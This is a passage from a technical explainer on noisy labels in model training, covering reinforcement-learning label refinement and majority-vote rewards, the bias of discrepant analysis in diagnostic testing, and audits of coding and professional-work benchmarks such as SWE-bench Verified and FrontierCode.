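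If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the average falls to −0.98. The best output's score then grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.98 ≈ 0.020, while the mediocre output's score shrinks slightly. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start.

They tested this idea by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. One grader gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave credit only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the model could end up learning only the easy one with partial credit, but could learn both with the stricter grader. When the two were about equally easy, both graders tended to work well. In some other cases with one much harder instruction, the model learned both quickly with partial credit, and the stricter grader failed.

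## Training methods that tolerate or repair wrong labels

A developer who knows that some labels are wrong, but not which ones, can allow for the average error rate, skip disputed examples, soften the labels, replace them with the model's own answers, or train without labels. Each method assumes something about the errors, and predictable errors often violate that assumption.

### Correcting for known error rates

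Suppose annotators mark 20% of true yeses as no and 10% of true noes as yes. Song and colleagues describe two ways to include such error rates in the loss.

*Forward correction* converts the model's output into a prediction of the label before scoring it. If the model gives yes a probability p, the label should be yes with probability 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p). At p = 1, the predicted chance of a no label is 20%, so a no label incurs a penalty of −ln 0.2 = 1.61, where ordinary log loss would be infinite. If the true answer is yes, the average penalty is lowest at p = 1, so random errors no longer train the model to understate its confidence.

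*Backward correction* leaves the output alone and changes the loss. Let Y be the ordinary loss for a yes label and N the ordinary loss for a no label. The corrected losses are

yes label: (0.9Y − 0.2N)/0.7

no label: (0.8N − 0.1Y)/0.7

where 0.7 is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1. If the model gives yes a probability of 90%, Y is 0.105 and N is 2.303, so the corrected losses are −0.52 and 2.62. When the true answer is yes, 80% of labels produce the first loss and 20% produce the second. The average is 0.105, exactly the loss from a correct label. With more than two possible answers, the method multiplies the list of losses by the inverse of a matrix of error rates.

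Developers can correct rewards in a similar way. If a grader accepts 10% of wrong rollouts and rejects 20% of correct ones, the developer can subtract 0.1 from each reward and divide by 0.7. An accepted rollout then gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14, so correct rollouts average 1 and wrong ones average 0. But this correction doesn't change the advantages in GRPO, because GRPO's advantage calculation cancels any shift or rescaling that is the same for every rollout.

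Some loss functions tolerate random label errors even when the error rates are unknown. Suppose p is the model's predicted probability of yes, the penalty is 1 − p for a yes label and p for a no label, and 20% of labels are wrong in each direction. When the true answer is yes, the average penalty is 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which is lowest at p = 1. Song and colleagues note that such losses work well only on easy tasks or with few classes, and that they can slow training.

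These corrections assume that errors are equally common on all inputs with the same true answer. Suppose instead that the mislabelled 20% of yeses make up one type that the model can recognize, so every input of that type is labelled no. Under forward correction, a model that is certain of yes has a loss of 1.61 on each of them, while one that is certain of no has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11, so training still teaches the wrong answer. The developer would have to enter an error rate of 100% for that type, which requires having already found the pattern.

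Rescaling the reward cannot fix a wrong answer key either, because if the key matches the model's usual mistake, multiplying the reward by a positive number still favours that mistake. Zhu and Kang tested PGFC, a forward-correction method for reinforcement learning, and gave it the true error rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate. With half the labels wrong, it did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. With the human errors in the BIRD database questions, models trained with PGFC were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on corrected labels.

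### Leaving disputed examples out

Another approach multiplies each example's loss by a weight, which is low or zero for examples whose labels are suspect. A common way to find these examples is to look for high loss early in training, because neural networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones.

This rule works badly in reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues kept only low-loss problems from a set with 50% active errors, the model became less accurate than before training. Keeping a random selection of problems hurt accuracy far less. A low loss here often means that the rollouts were all correct or all incorrect, so the model learns little from the problem.

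Even a perfect selection rule has a limited benefit. A dropped question has no effect on the update, much like a question with an inactive wrong label. The difference between active and inactive errors in Yang and colleagues' experiments therefore roughly estimates the gain from dropping every active error. That gain is 0.6 points on mathematics and 8.1 on other subjects when half the labels are wrong, and 14.5 points on mathematics when 90% are wrong.

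Dropping examples can also remove the hard cases most useful for training. Suppose a set of 1,000 X-rays includes 50 with a rare fracture, all correctly labelled, and 30 ordinary X-rays with wrong labels. Early in training, the model's predictions differ from all 30 wrong labels and miss 40 of the fractures. Dropping the 70 X-rays where prediction and label differ raises label accuracy from 97% to 100% but leaves only ten fractures to learn from.

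*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) used a more careful rule to train a model that scores individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. No experts had labelled the steps. A language model judged each step under three prompts, and three other models tried to complete the reasoning from that point, which showed how often it led to the right final answer. The majority of these judgements became the label.

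The team then measured agreement among the judgements of each step and, separately, among the judgements of its 20 most similar steps. About 62% of the labels had high agreement on both measures. Training on these labels alone gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 64% on a type of cell not used in training, almost the same as training on all the labels.

Adding back discarded steps whose own judgements conflicted but whose neighbours had reliable labels improved the result. In some tests, adding steps with low agreement on both measures also helped a little. Chan and colleagues suggest that some steps in this second group have wrong labels, while others are merely hard. Checking for agreement also cannot reveal a mistake that all the judges make.

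In object detection, a developer can exclude part of an image from the loss. Excluding the region around an unlabelled apple stops the apple from counting as background, but it doesn't teach the detector that the region contains an apple. Developers can exclude KITTI's "don't care" regions, which mark areas with unlabelled objects, in this way.

Ignoring every confident detection that lacks a label is riskier. Most such detections in the COCO test by Penquitt and colleagues did not point to a label error. Training would stop penalizing those too, so the detector could keep reporting objects that aren't there.

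### Soft labels and defensible minority answers

Soft labels keep a disputed example in training but reduce the penalty for the less popular answer. Suppose 8 of 11 annotators call an object a cup and 3 call it a bowl. A majority label trains the model to give "bowl" a probability of 0%, while a soft label trains it to give 27%. If the model currently gives "bowl" 50%, the gradient pushing that answer down is 0.50 with the majority label and 0.23 with the soft label.

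Training on soft labels works well if the split among annotators reflects how plausible each answer is, but the model will still favor the majority's answer when the minority is right. If one of three doctors notices a faint microaneurysm, the soft label gives disease a probability of one-third, and a model that fits it will choose "healthy" if it must give one answer. The probability is still useful if a clinic refers every patient with at least a 20% chance of disease. If all three doctors miss the sign, the soft label is identical to the wrong hard label.

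When each example has only one label, *label smoothing* spreads a small share of the probability evenly over all the answers. With ten possible answers and a share of 10%, the stored label gets 91% and each alternative gets 1%. The method requires no extra annotation, but it treats a sensible alternative the same as an absurd one. In Yang and colleagues' tests, smoothing helped slightly with inactive errors and made results worse with active ones.

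Soft labels are also only as good as the votes they come from, and their benefits in training can be modest, as Penquitt and colleagues found with detectors.

### Online label refinement

Some methods go further and replace the label with the model's own prediction. Song and colleagues trace this idea to *bootstrapping*, which trains on a weighted average of the stored label and the model's prediction, as the confidence loss later did. A later method, SELFIE, replaced labels only where the model had repeatedly given the same prediction. Song and colleagues warn that a network can overfit to wrong replacements when a dataset has many easily confused classes.

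Yang and colleagues adapted replacement to reinforcement learning. Their *online label refinement* trains on the original labels for an initial period, with the best results at about five passes through the data. It applies these steps to each problem:

1. On every pass, it records the most common answer among the rollouts and the share of rollouts that gave it.
2. It fits a straight line to the recorded shares. The slope must be above a threshold, which worked best at 0.05 per pass.
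3. It checks that the current majority answer is also the one that has been the majority most often so far.
4. If both conditions hold, the majority answer replaces the label when the grader calculates rewards. Otherwise, the original label stays in use.

In the Sasha problem, the key is 14 and the true answer is 18. Suppose 18 is the majority answer on each of the first five passes, appearing in three, four, four, five and six of the eight rollouts. The slope is 0.0875 and the majority has never changed, so 18 replaces 14. The six correct rollouts now have an advantage of +0.58, instead of the −0.58 they would have had under the old key.

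The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for Qwen3-4B-Base, with and without refinement.

| Share of labels that were wrong | Inactive errors, without | Inactive errors, with | Active errors, without | Active errors, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
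| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

With inactive errors in 50% of the labels, refinement raised accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the same as with only 10% of the labels wrong. With active errors, the refined model did better at a 50% error rate than at 30%, which suggests that some of the variation in the gains comes from chance differences between runs. Yang and colleagues tested different thresholds and initial periods at the 50% rate, so the chosen settings may suit that rate best. With 4,000 training problems instead of 800 and half the labels wrong, the gains were 5.6 points for inactive errors and 3.6 for active ones.

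The theory behind refinement assumes that the true answer starts out more likely than the wrong label. If the true answer is also more likely than every other answer, extra rollouts quickly reduce the chance that the vote picks a wrong replacement. But if a wrong answer is the most likely, extra rollouts increase its chance of winning the vote.

For example, suppose a problem states that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The key correctly lists the ball's price as 5 cents, but the model usually subtracts $1 from $1.10 and answers 10 cents, and other training problems strengthen this habit. On the first five passes, four, five, five, six and seven of the eight rollouts answer 10 cents. The slope is again 0.0875 and the majority is stable, so 10 cents replaces the correct key. The advantage of the one rollout that answers 5 cents changes from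 +2.65 to −2.65.

The rule might restore the correct key too late to help. If all eight rollouts give 10 cents from the sixth pass onwards, the slope over the whole history falls below 0.05 by the twelfth pass, and the rule restores the key. By then no rollout matches it, so it has no effect.

Such cases seem to have been uncommon in Yang and colleagues' data. With 50% active errors, the method selected more than 40% of the problems, and over 90% of the majority answers it selected were right. Using only one of its two conditions made the selection about 20% less accurate. The same rule could do much worse on a subject where most of the model's stable answers are misconceptions.

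### Rewarding agreement without labels

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL; Zuo et al., 2025) uses no stored labels. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if its answer is the most common in its group. On the Sasha problem, six rollouts ending in 18 would win the vote whatever the answer key was.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result in which TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, although this model may have memorized parts of that test. *CoRE* (2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 points over the untrained models across 42 combinations of models and tests.

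Wilson and colleagues explain how training on wrong majority votes can still help. Each update combines the evidence from many questions, and a question's own rollouts accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. In a batch of 256 questions, errors that push the model in unrelated directions add up to only about 16 times the size of one error (the square root of 256), while a push that all the questions share adds up to 256 times its size. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the update still favoured correct answers on 82% of those 76.

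The team confirmed that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. They reversed the rewards of about 20% of responses, first at random and then by a rule that penalized the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. They then measured how closely the direction of each update matched that of training on true answers, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The match was about 1 for random errors and 0.29 for rule-based errors. When the rule affected 31% of responses, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

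Training on true answers still produced a better model. After 20 steps, the accuracy of majority answers on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true answers. The run used 256 problems per step from a set of about 29,000, so it rarely, if ever, repeated a problem. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors could build up when training revisits problems or when a model makes the same mistake on many of them.

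When a model trains repeatedly on a fixed set of questions, its answer to each one can become permanent. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. They continued some runs for 300 steps, and the models' answers to the 1,792 decided questions in those runs did not change afterward.

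When two answers start close together, chance in the first few votes can decide the winner. Hwang and colleagues show that, in a simplified model with small training steps, the second most likely answer wins with roughly the probability that

σ√η Z > the starting gap,

where η is the step size, σ measures the noise in the votes and Z is a standard normal random number. The gap is the difference between the two answers' logits. If it is half of σ√η, the second answer wins about 31% of the time. Smaller steps make the initial leader more likely to win, whether or not it is right. In a real network, training on the less popular answers can also shift the odds between the two leaders.

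*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a wrong majority answer makes it more common, and so more likely to win the next vote. The share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the method is least reliable on the hard questions, where a developer would most like help. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names this failure after the early period when a correct minority answer can still recover.

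Several remedies are meant to protect that minority. *Tool Verification* gives more weight to votes that pass an external check. *CoRE* also uses the model's confidence and how far different lines of reasoning support one another. It beat simple voting by up to 7.5 points when the vote was uncertain, but by only 1.3 points on average. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) adds a bonus for rare answers. A fixed bonus prevents collapse if the algorithm adds it before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but not if it adds it afterwards, because the size needed then changes with the model's answers.

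### Why tests of these methods disagree

Yang and colleagues compared several methods on the same 800 problems with half the labels wrong. The figures are average accuracies. TTRL ignores the labels, so its results are the same for both kinds of error.

| Method | Mathematics, active errors | Other subjects, active errors | Mathematics, inactive errors | Other subjects, inactive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
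| Plain GRPO | 35.5% | 49.1% | 36.1% | 57.2% |
| Keeping low-loss problems | 18.1% | 22.9% | 36.6% | 51.6% |
| Keeping random problems | 34.8% | 35.5% | 38.0% | 55.0% |
| Label smoothing | 35.1% | 42.4% | 37.9% | 57.9% |
| Penalty for overconfidence | 36.6% | 56.2% | 38.1% | 58.4% |
| Online label refinement | 41.9% | 53.9% | 44.9% | 61.0% |
| TTRL | 36.9% | 57.7% | 36.9% | 57.7% |

Refinement did best on mathematics with both kinds of error. On other subjects with active errors, TTRL and the overconfidence penalty both did better than refinement. Labels that match a model's mistakes can therefore be worse than no labels, even after partial repair.

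Zhu and Kang reached a much more pessimistic conclusion after testing PGFC and four other variants of GRPO with half the labels wrong. No variant beat plain GRPO by more than 2% on every test, and all were 3.1% to 7.3% less accurate than plain GRPO trained on clean labels.

The two studies tested different kinds of repair. Zhu and Kang's five algorithms weight, limit or select updates differently, but none replaces a label. Two discard groups in which every rollout has the same reward, which removes inactive errors, which were already harmless, and keeps active ones. Online label refinement, by contrast, changes the answer that earns the reward.

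The errors also differed, since Zhu and Kang's wrong answers stayed fixed during training while Yang and colleagues' active errors changed with the model's rollouts. Refinement needs the true answer to be ahead of the wrong ones, which is less likely on questions where the model's own wrong answer supplied the label. Neither team tested this directly by running online label refinement on Zhu and Kang's dataset. Gupta and Joshi found the same gap across their survey, with most remedies tested against only one kind of error.

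### Finding wrong labels with a trained model

For data with a fixed set of classes, developers can also search for the wrong labels. Checking where a model disagrees with its training labels works early in training but fails once the model has memorized them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using a set of small photographs in which 39.4% of the labels were wrong. The model disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after two passes through the data, but with only 0.6% after 40 passes.

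Their method, from November 2026, can still find many of the errors in the finished model. It uses each example's gradient, which shows how training would change the model's parameters to fit that example better:

1. For each example, it takes the size of the gradient for each parameter in part of the network and divides by the total. This leaves a pattern that shows where the changes would fall, but not how large they would be.
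2. It averages the patterns of all examples with the same label.
3. It finds the other class whose average pattern is closest to the example's, and recalculates the pattern as if the example had that label.
4. It flags the example if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted the old class.

Suppose an annotator labelled a cat as a dog. Once the model has memorized the label, the example's gradient is tiny, but its pattern still combines the features of a cat with the label of a dog, which is unusual for either class. Changing the label to "cat" produces a pattern much like those of other cats.

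On the photographs, the method found 72% of the wrong labels after 40 passes, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Li and colleagues then retrained models without the flagged examples in 22 combinations of image datasets, error types and networks. Accuracy rose in all 22, by 11.6 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points. On correctly labelled data, the method removed at most 1.2% of the examples and had almost no effect on accuracy.

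An older method, *confident learning*, trains extra models and flags a label when a model that was not trained on that example gives it a low probability. With four extra models, average accuracy after retraining was 90.3%, compared with 90.2% for the new method. Confident learning found more of the wrong labels but also flagged more correct ones. A developer who has saved a copy of the model from early in training may need neither method, since that copy's loss separated right labels from wrong ones about as well.

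The new method was much weaker on text. In tests with about 40% of the labels wrong, it usually flagged only 1% to 12% of the examples once the models had memorized them. It also calculates each class's average pattern from the given labels, so if annotators call most wolves dogs, the average for "dog" will include many wolves and the errors will look more normal.

Even for images, the method is better at flagging wrong labels than at proposing the right ones. In 19 of the tests, the class it proposed for a wrong label was correct 39% to 93% of the time, with a median of 73%. Automatic relabelling would therefore introduce many new errors, but a person checking the flagged examples could correct their labels.

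## Reviewing disagreements between model and label

A trained model can show a developer which labels to doubt, but someone still has to decide which answer is right. A careful review has five steps:

1. The developer runs every model under comparison on the labelled examples and collects the cases where any of them disagrees with the reference label.
2. The developer hides which answer came from a model and which from the label, and shuffles their order.
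3. Several experts who had no part in making the labels or the models judge each case separately. They can also answer that neither is right or that the evidence does not settle the case.
4. The developer corrects a label where the experts agree that it is wrong, and stores a soft label where they remain split.
5. The developer rescores every model on the corrected labels.

The first step includes every model because reviewing only one model's disagreements favours that model. Suppose 20 labels in a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions are wrong. Model A is right on ten of those questions and repeats the wrong label on the other ten, and model B does the reverse. Both answer everything else correctly, so both are 99% accurate and score 99% against the labels. If experts review only A's disagreements, they correct the ten labels that A had contradicted. A's score rises to 100% and B's falls to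 98%, although the two models are equally accurate.

Collecting disagreements from both models solves this problem, but the experts still never review cases where every model agrees with a wrong label. Medical statisticians have argued about the consequences since the 1990s.

### Discrepant analysis in diagnostic testing

Laboratories often have to evaluate a new test against an older one that makes mistakes. For chlamydia, the older test was cell culture, which rarely gives a false alarm but misses some infections. A more sensitive test therefore appears to be wrong when it detects infections that culture missed. To fix this, many laboratories used *discrepant analysis*, or discrepant resolution: they ran a third test, the *resolver*, on the samples where the first two disagreed, and changed the record to match its result.

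In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, Hadgu (1996) objected that discrepant analysis makes a new test's sensitivity and specificity look too high, even when the resolver is perfect. By then laboratories had used the method for at least 12 years, according to Alonzo and Pepe (1998) in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*. They report that in 1997 and 1998 Miller and others confirmed the bias with algebra and numerical examples.

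The bias arises because a retest can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes that even a coin flip used as the resolver would improve the apparent agreement. An example in the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) has 220 patients, 51 of whom have the disease. The new test and the old one disagree on nine patients, and a perfect resolver finds the new test right on eight of them. The tests agree on the other 211, but both are wrong on seven of these, missing six patients with the disease and giving one false alarm.

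| Measure of the new test | All 220 patients checked | Only the nine disagreements checked |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86.3% | 97.8% |
| Specificity | 99.4% | 100% |
| Share of results counted as right | 96.4% | 99.5% |

The seven shared errors do most damage to sensitivity, because only 51 patients have the disease and both tests miss six of them.

Alonzo and Pepe found a similar effect in real data from 324 patients at clinics in China and Taiwan. With culture as the reference, the new test had a sensitivity of 87.0%. Retesting the ten disagreements by PCR, a method that copies and detects DNA, raised it to 92.3%. They then used a *composite reference*, which counted a patient as infected if either culture or PCR was positive, regardless of the new test's result. This required PCR results for the 294 samples that were negative on both culture and the new test. Two of them were positive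 by PCR, and the new test's sensitivity was 82.8%. If nine had been positive, it would have been 66.7%.

### The bias in 1,000 cases

The same arithmetic applies to a model and its labels. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the labels are 90% accurate, the model is 85% accurate, and their errors are independent.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 765 | 85 |
| Model wrong | 135 | 15 |

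The model and the label disagree on 220 of 1,000 cases and agree on the other 780, including 15 where both are wrong. A perfect panel that reviewed only the disagreements would find the label right on 135 and the model right on 85. Counting all 780 agreements as correct then gives 915 correct cases for the labels and 865 for the model. The 15 shared errors make both accuracies 1.5 percentage points too high, but the labels' five-point lead is correct.

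| Who reviews the 220 disagreements | Reported accuracy of labels | Reported accuracy of model |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect panel | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| A panel that is wrong 30% of the time, whichever side is right | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| A panel that accepts the model's answer in 30% of the cases where it is wrong, and makes no other mistakes | about 87.5% | about 90.6% |

In the last row, the panel wrongly accepts about 40 of the model's 135 errors, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the model had overtaken its labels. This happens once the panel accepts more than 18.5% of those errors. A panel whose mistakes fall equally on both sides keeps the right order until it is wrong half the time, so bias towards the model is much more dangerous here than ordinary carelessness.

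Shared errors are a bigger problem when the model has trained on similar labels and learned some of their mistakes. Suppose the labels are still 90% accurate and the model 85%, but the model repeats 60 of the 100 label errors. A perfect panel would then see only 130 disagreements and report accuracies of 96% for the labels and 91% for the model, both six points too high.

Reviewing disagreements can still be better than doing nothing. In the original example, the model scores 78% against the uncorrected labels, seven points below its true accuracy. After review by the perfect panel, its score is only 1.5 points above its true accuracy. In *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) compared discrepant analysis with several alternatives and found it preferable in some scenarios, despite the criticism. The review is also a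 reasonable way to find wrong labels, but it becomes misleading when a developer reports the new score as the model's accuracy.

### Blinding the panel and sampling agreements

A panel of experts may favor the model's answer because they know it is the model's, or because they were shown it as a proposal, which annotators tend to accept. For short answers, the best protection is to show the experts only the question and have them answer it themselves. The developer can then mix in cases where the model and label agreed, and the experts cannot tell which cases are disagreements. With longer answers, experts usually have to read both, and the style may reveal which one is the model's even if neither is named.

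A panel can also favour the model because both make the same mistakes. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens*, a meta-analysis of tests for stomach infections, describes four studies that used PCR-based methods to settle disagreements between a PCR-based test and older methods. These methods would be expected to agree with the new test. They generally did when only the new test was positive, but when only the older methods were positive, they more often agreed with the older methods. A developer who asks one language model to judge another's disagreements with its labels takes a similar risk, since both models may have learned the same misconceptions. Hiding the source of each answer does not remove that risk.

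To measure the shared errors, the developer has to send some of the agreements to the panel too. FDA says that unbiased estimates require both this step and a resolver that is itself an accepted reference standard. In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose the panel reviews all 220 disagreements and a random 156 of the 780 agreements, for a total of 376 cases instead of 1,000. Each sampled agreement represents five (780/156). About three of the 156 should be shared errors, which gives an estimate of 15 in the full set. Subtracting 15 from each of the totals that a perfect panel would count as correct after reviewing only the disagreements, 915 and 865, gives the true accuracies of 90% and 85%.

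In general, each reviewed case counts as one divided by its chance of selection. If the developer samples one in ten of the confident agreements and half of the doubtful ones, an error shared by the model and the label counts as ten cases in the first group and two in the second.

The estimate is uncertain because shared errors are rare. A sample of 156 might easily contain one or five of them instead of three, and each changes the estimate by half a percentage point. But this shifts both accuracies equally, so it does not affect the comparison between the model and its labels. In Alonzo and Pepe's data, retesting only half of the samples that were negative on both tests would have increased the standard error of the sensitivity estimate by 15%.

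Sampling does not correct a panel's bias towards the model. A developer can check for this bias by including some cases whose true answers are known, then counting how often the panel wrongly sides with the model and how often it wrongly sides with the label.

Some medical studies now keep the review separate from the main score. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026), an independent laboratory that did not know the original results retested every sample on which a new test and an established one disagreed. The researchers reported the laboratory's findings but did not use them to reclassify the disagreements in the main analysis. Benchmark developers could similarly publish the score on the old labels next to the corrected one.

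### What a review costs

The cost of review depends mainly on how long an expert needs per case. Penquitt and colleagues timed this work in their 2025 study of pedestrians in the KITTI dataset. A label-error detector proposed boxes, and 11 annotators judged whether each one contained a pedestrian, which took them about 38 seconds per box in total. Drawing a new box took about 44 seconds, and annotators would still have had to check what was in it.

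Better answers took longer to collect. Asking first whether the object was a real human and then what the person was doing raised the review time to 57 seconds per box, and extra votes on disputed boxes raised it to 78 seconds. Penquitt and colleagues warn that a low-quality review may introduce more errors than it fixes.

Deciding whether an image shows a pedestrian takes seconds, but retina specialists need far longer to discuss a photograph until they agree. When the task is to write a report or a computer program, many answers may be good, so the experts first have to decide what makes one acceptable.

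### Comparing with a human answer

When a task has many good answers, a developer can have a grader compare the model's answer with the human-written reference answer and pick the better one. A model that improves on the reference then gets credit for it.

In an early example, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries as the reward. People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the references, 43% of the time. People tended to prefer longer summaries, but after adjustment for length they still preferred the best model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

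OpenAI later applied the idea to professional work. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as legal briefs and engineering plans, and supplied a finished example of each. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the example with a model's version without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

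The graders took more than an hour on average to make each comparison. They agreed with one another only about 71% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence that one answer is better. A success rate that counts ties as successes is also easy to misread, because a model that tied every comparison would score 100% without doing better than the professional.

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, grades replies against lists of criteria instead of a competing answer. The lists were written by 262 physicians for 5,000 conversations about health, with criteria such as whether a reply advises emergency care when the symptoms call for it. A model checks each reply against the list. The team also asked physicians to improve on models' replies. They could improve on replies from September 2024 models, but not on those from April 2025 models. If the physicians'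 replies had been the reference labels, the later models would have lost points for giving better replies.

Lists of criteria also limit the credit a reply can earn. A reply gets nothing for a correct and useful point that no physician listed, and it may lose points for contradicting a criterion that is wrong. Direct comparison allows credit for such a point, but only if the grader recognizes its value.

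### Code tests that reject correct solutions

A computer can grade a program by running tests on it, but someone has to write those tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems taken from bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code but not the tests, and it passes only if every test succeeds. The tests come from the human programmer's original fix, so a correct fix that works differently can fail them.

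OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and removing those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

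| Result of the audit | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that a correct solution need not have | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total with serious faults | 59.4% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the original programmer added. That name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails before the tests run. In another problem, the original fix dealt with three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

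The total is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. An honest model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, close to where progress had slowed.

A model can score higher if it already knows the original fix, just as it can by copying label errors in document classification. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not clearly ask for, but the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions.

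The audit is limited in the same way as discrepant analysis. OpenAI examined only problems that a model often failed, which is where false rejections would appear. A test that accepts wrong solutions makes a problem look easy, so problems with such tests would mostly be among the 362 that nobody rechecked. The 16.4% is therefore a minimum for the share of faulty problems, and the audit cannot show whether scores were too low overall. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and the research group Epoch AI now lists it as flawed.

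### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) judge code by whether a project's maintainers would *merge* it (accept it into the project) instead of whether it passes the tests. Their company, Cognition, worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects to write 150 tasks. A solution must meet some of a task's criteria to score at all, while the others affect only how high it scores.

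Several of the checks address the faults in SWE-bench Verified:

- A language model adapts the tests to a solution's own function names and error messages, so harmless differences do not cause a failure.
- The grader runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. Tests that pass there have not captured the problem.
- The task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, which exposes false acceptances, and then writes a valid solution unlike the original, which exposes false rejections.

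The company reports that the resulting rate of false acceptances is 81% lower than that of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommends as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours for the full set.

Whether a maintainer would merge code is a stricter standard than whether the code is correct, and it depends partly on convention. In one task, a model has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is exactly what the maintainer wanted, but the solution scores zero because a later change to the function could send the first line somewhere different from the rest. The zero is a false rejection if the score is meant to measure whether the program works, but it is right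 if the score is meant to measure whether the maintainer would accept the code.

The grader applies criteria that maintainers wrote beforehand, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Maintainers don't review each new solution, so a solution better than any they had imagined could still fail. The search for valid alternatives should make this less common.

In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version, with scores for two sets of tasks instead of three. Grading is still based on whether a change is good enough to merge.

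### Critiques that help reviewers

Reviewers can miss errors because they do not know where to look. A model can help by writing a critique that points to a possible fault. The reviewer then checks it, which takes less skill than finding the fault unaided.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them, which provided training examples with known errors. The trained critic then found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT's training data that human reviewers had rated flawless, most of them in tasks that did not involve code. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported problems that did not exist. People working with it made fewer false reports than the critic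 did alone, and found more bugs than people working without it.

The flawless ratings show why agreements need checking. The reviewer and the stored answer agreed in these cases, so searching for disagreements would not have found them.

By 2026, developers were also using models to criticize graders. The people who write FrontierCode's criteria first try to cheat them, and then Cognition asks its coding agent, Devin, to find ways they missed. A successful cheat is easy to confirm, because the criteria's writer can see that a bad solution received a good score.

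A critique can also bias a review. If the critic attacks only the label, the experts hear only one side, and in the example of 1,000 cases, 25 or 26 wrong decisions in the model's favour are enough to reverse the order. Having the critic examine both answers without knowing their source reduces this risk, but it does not help when the experts cannot tell a real fault from a plausible invented one.

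### When experts can no longer judge

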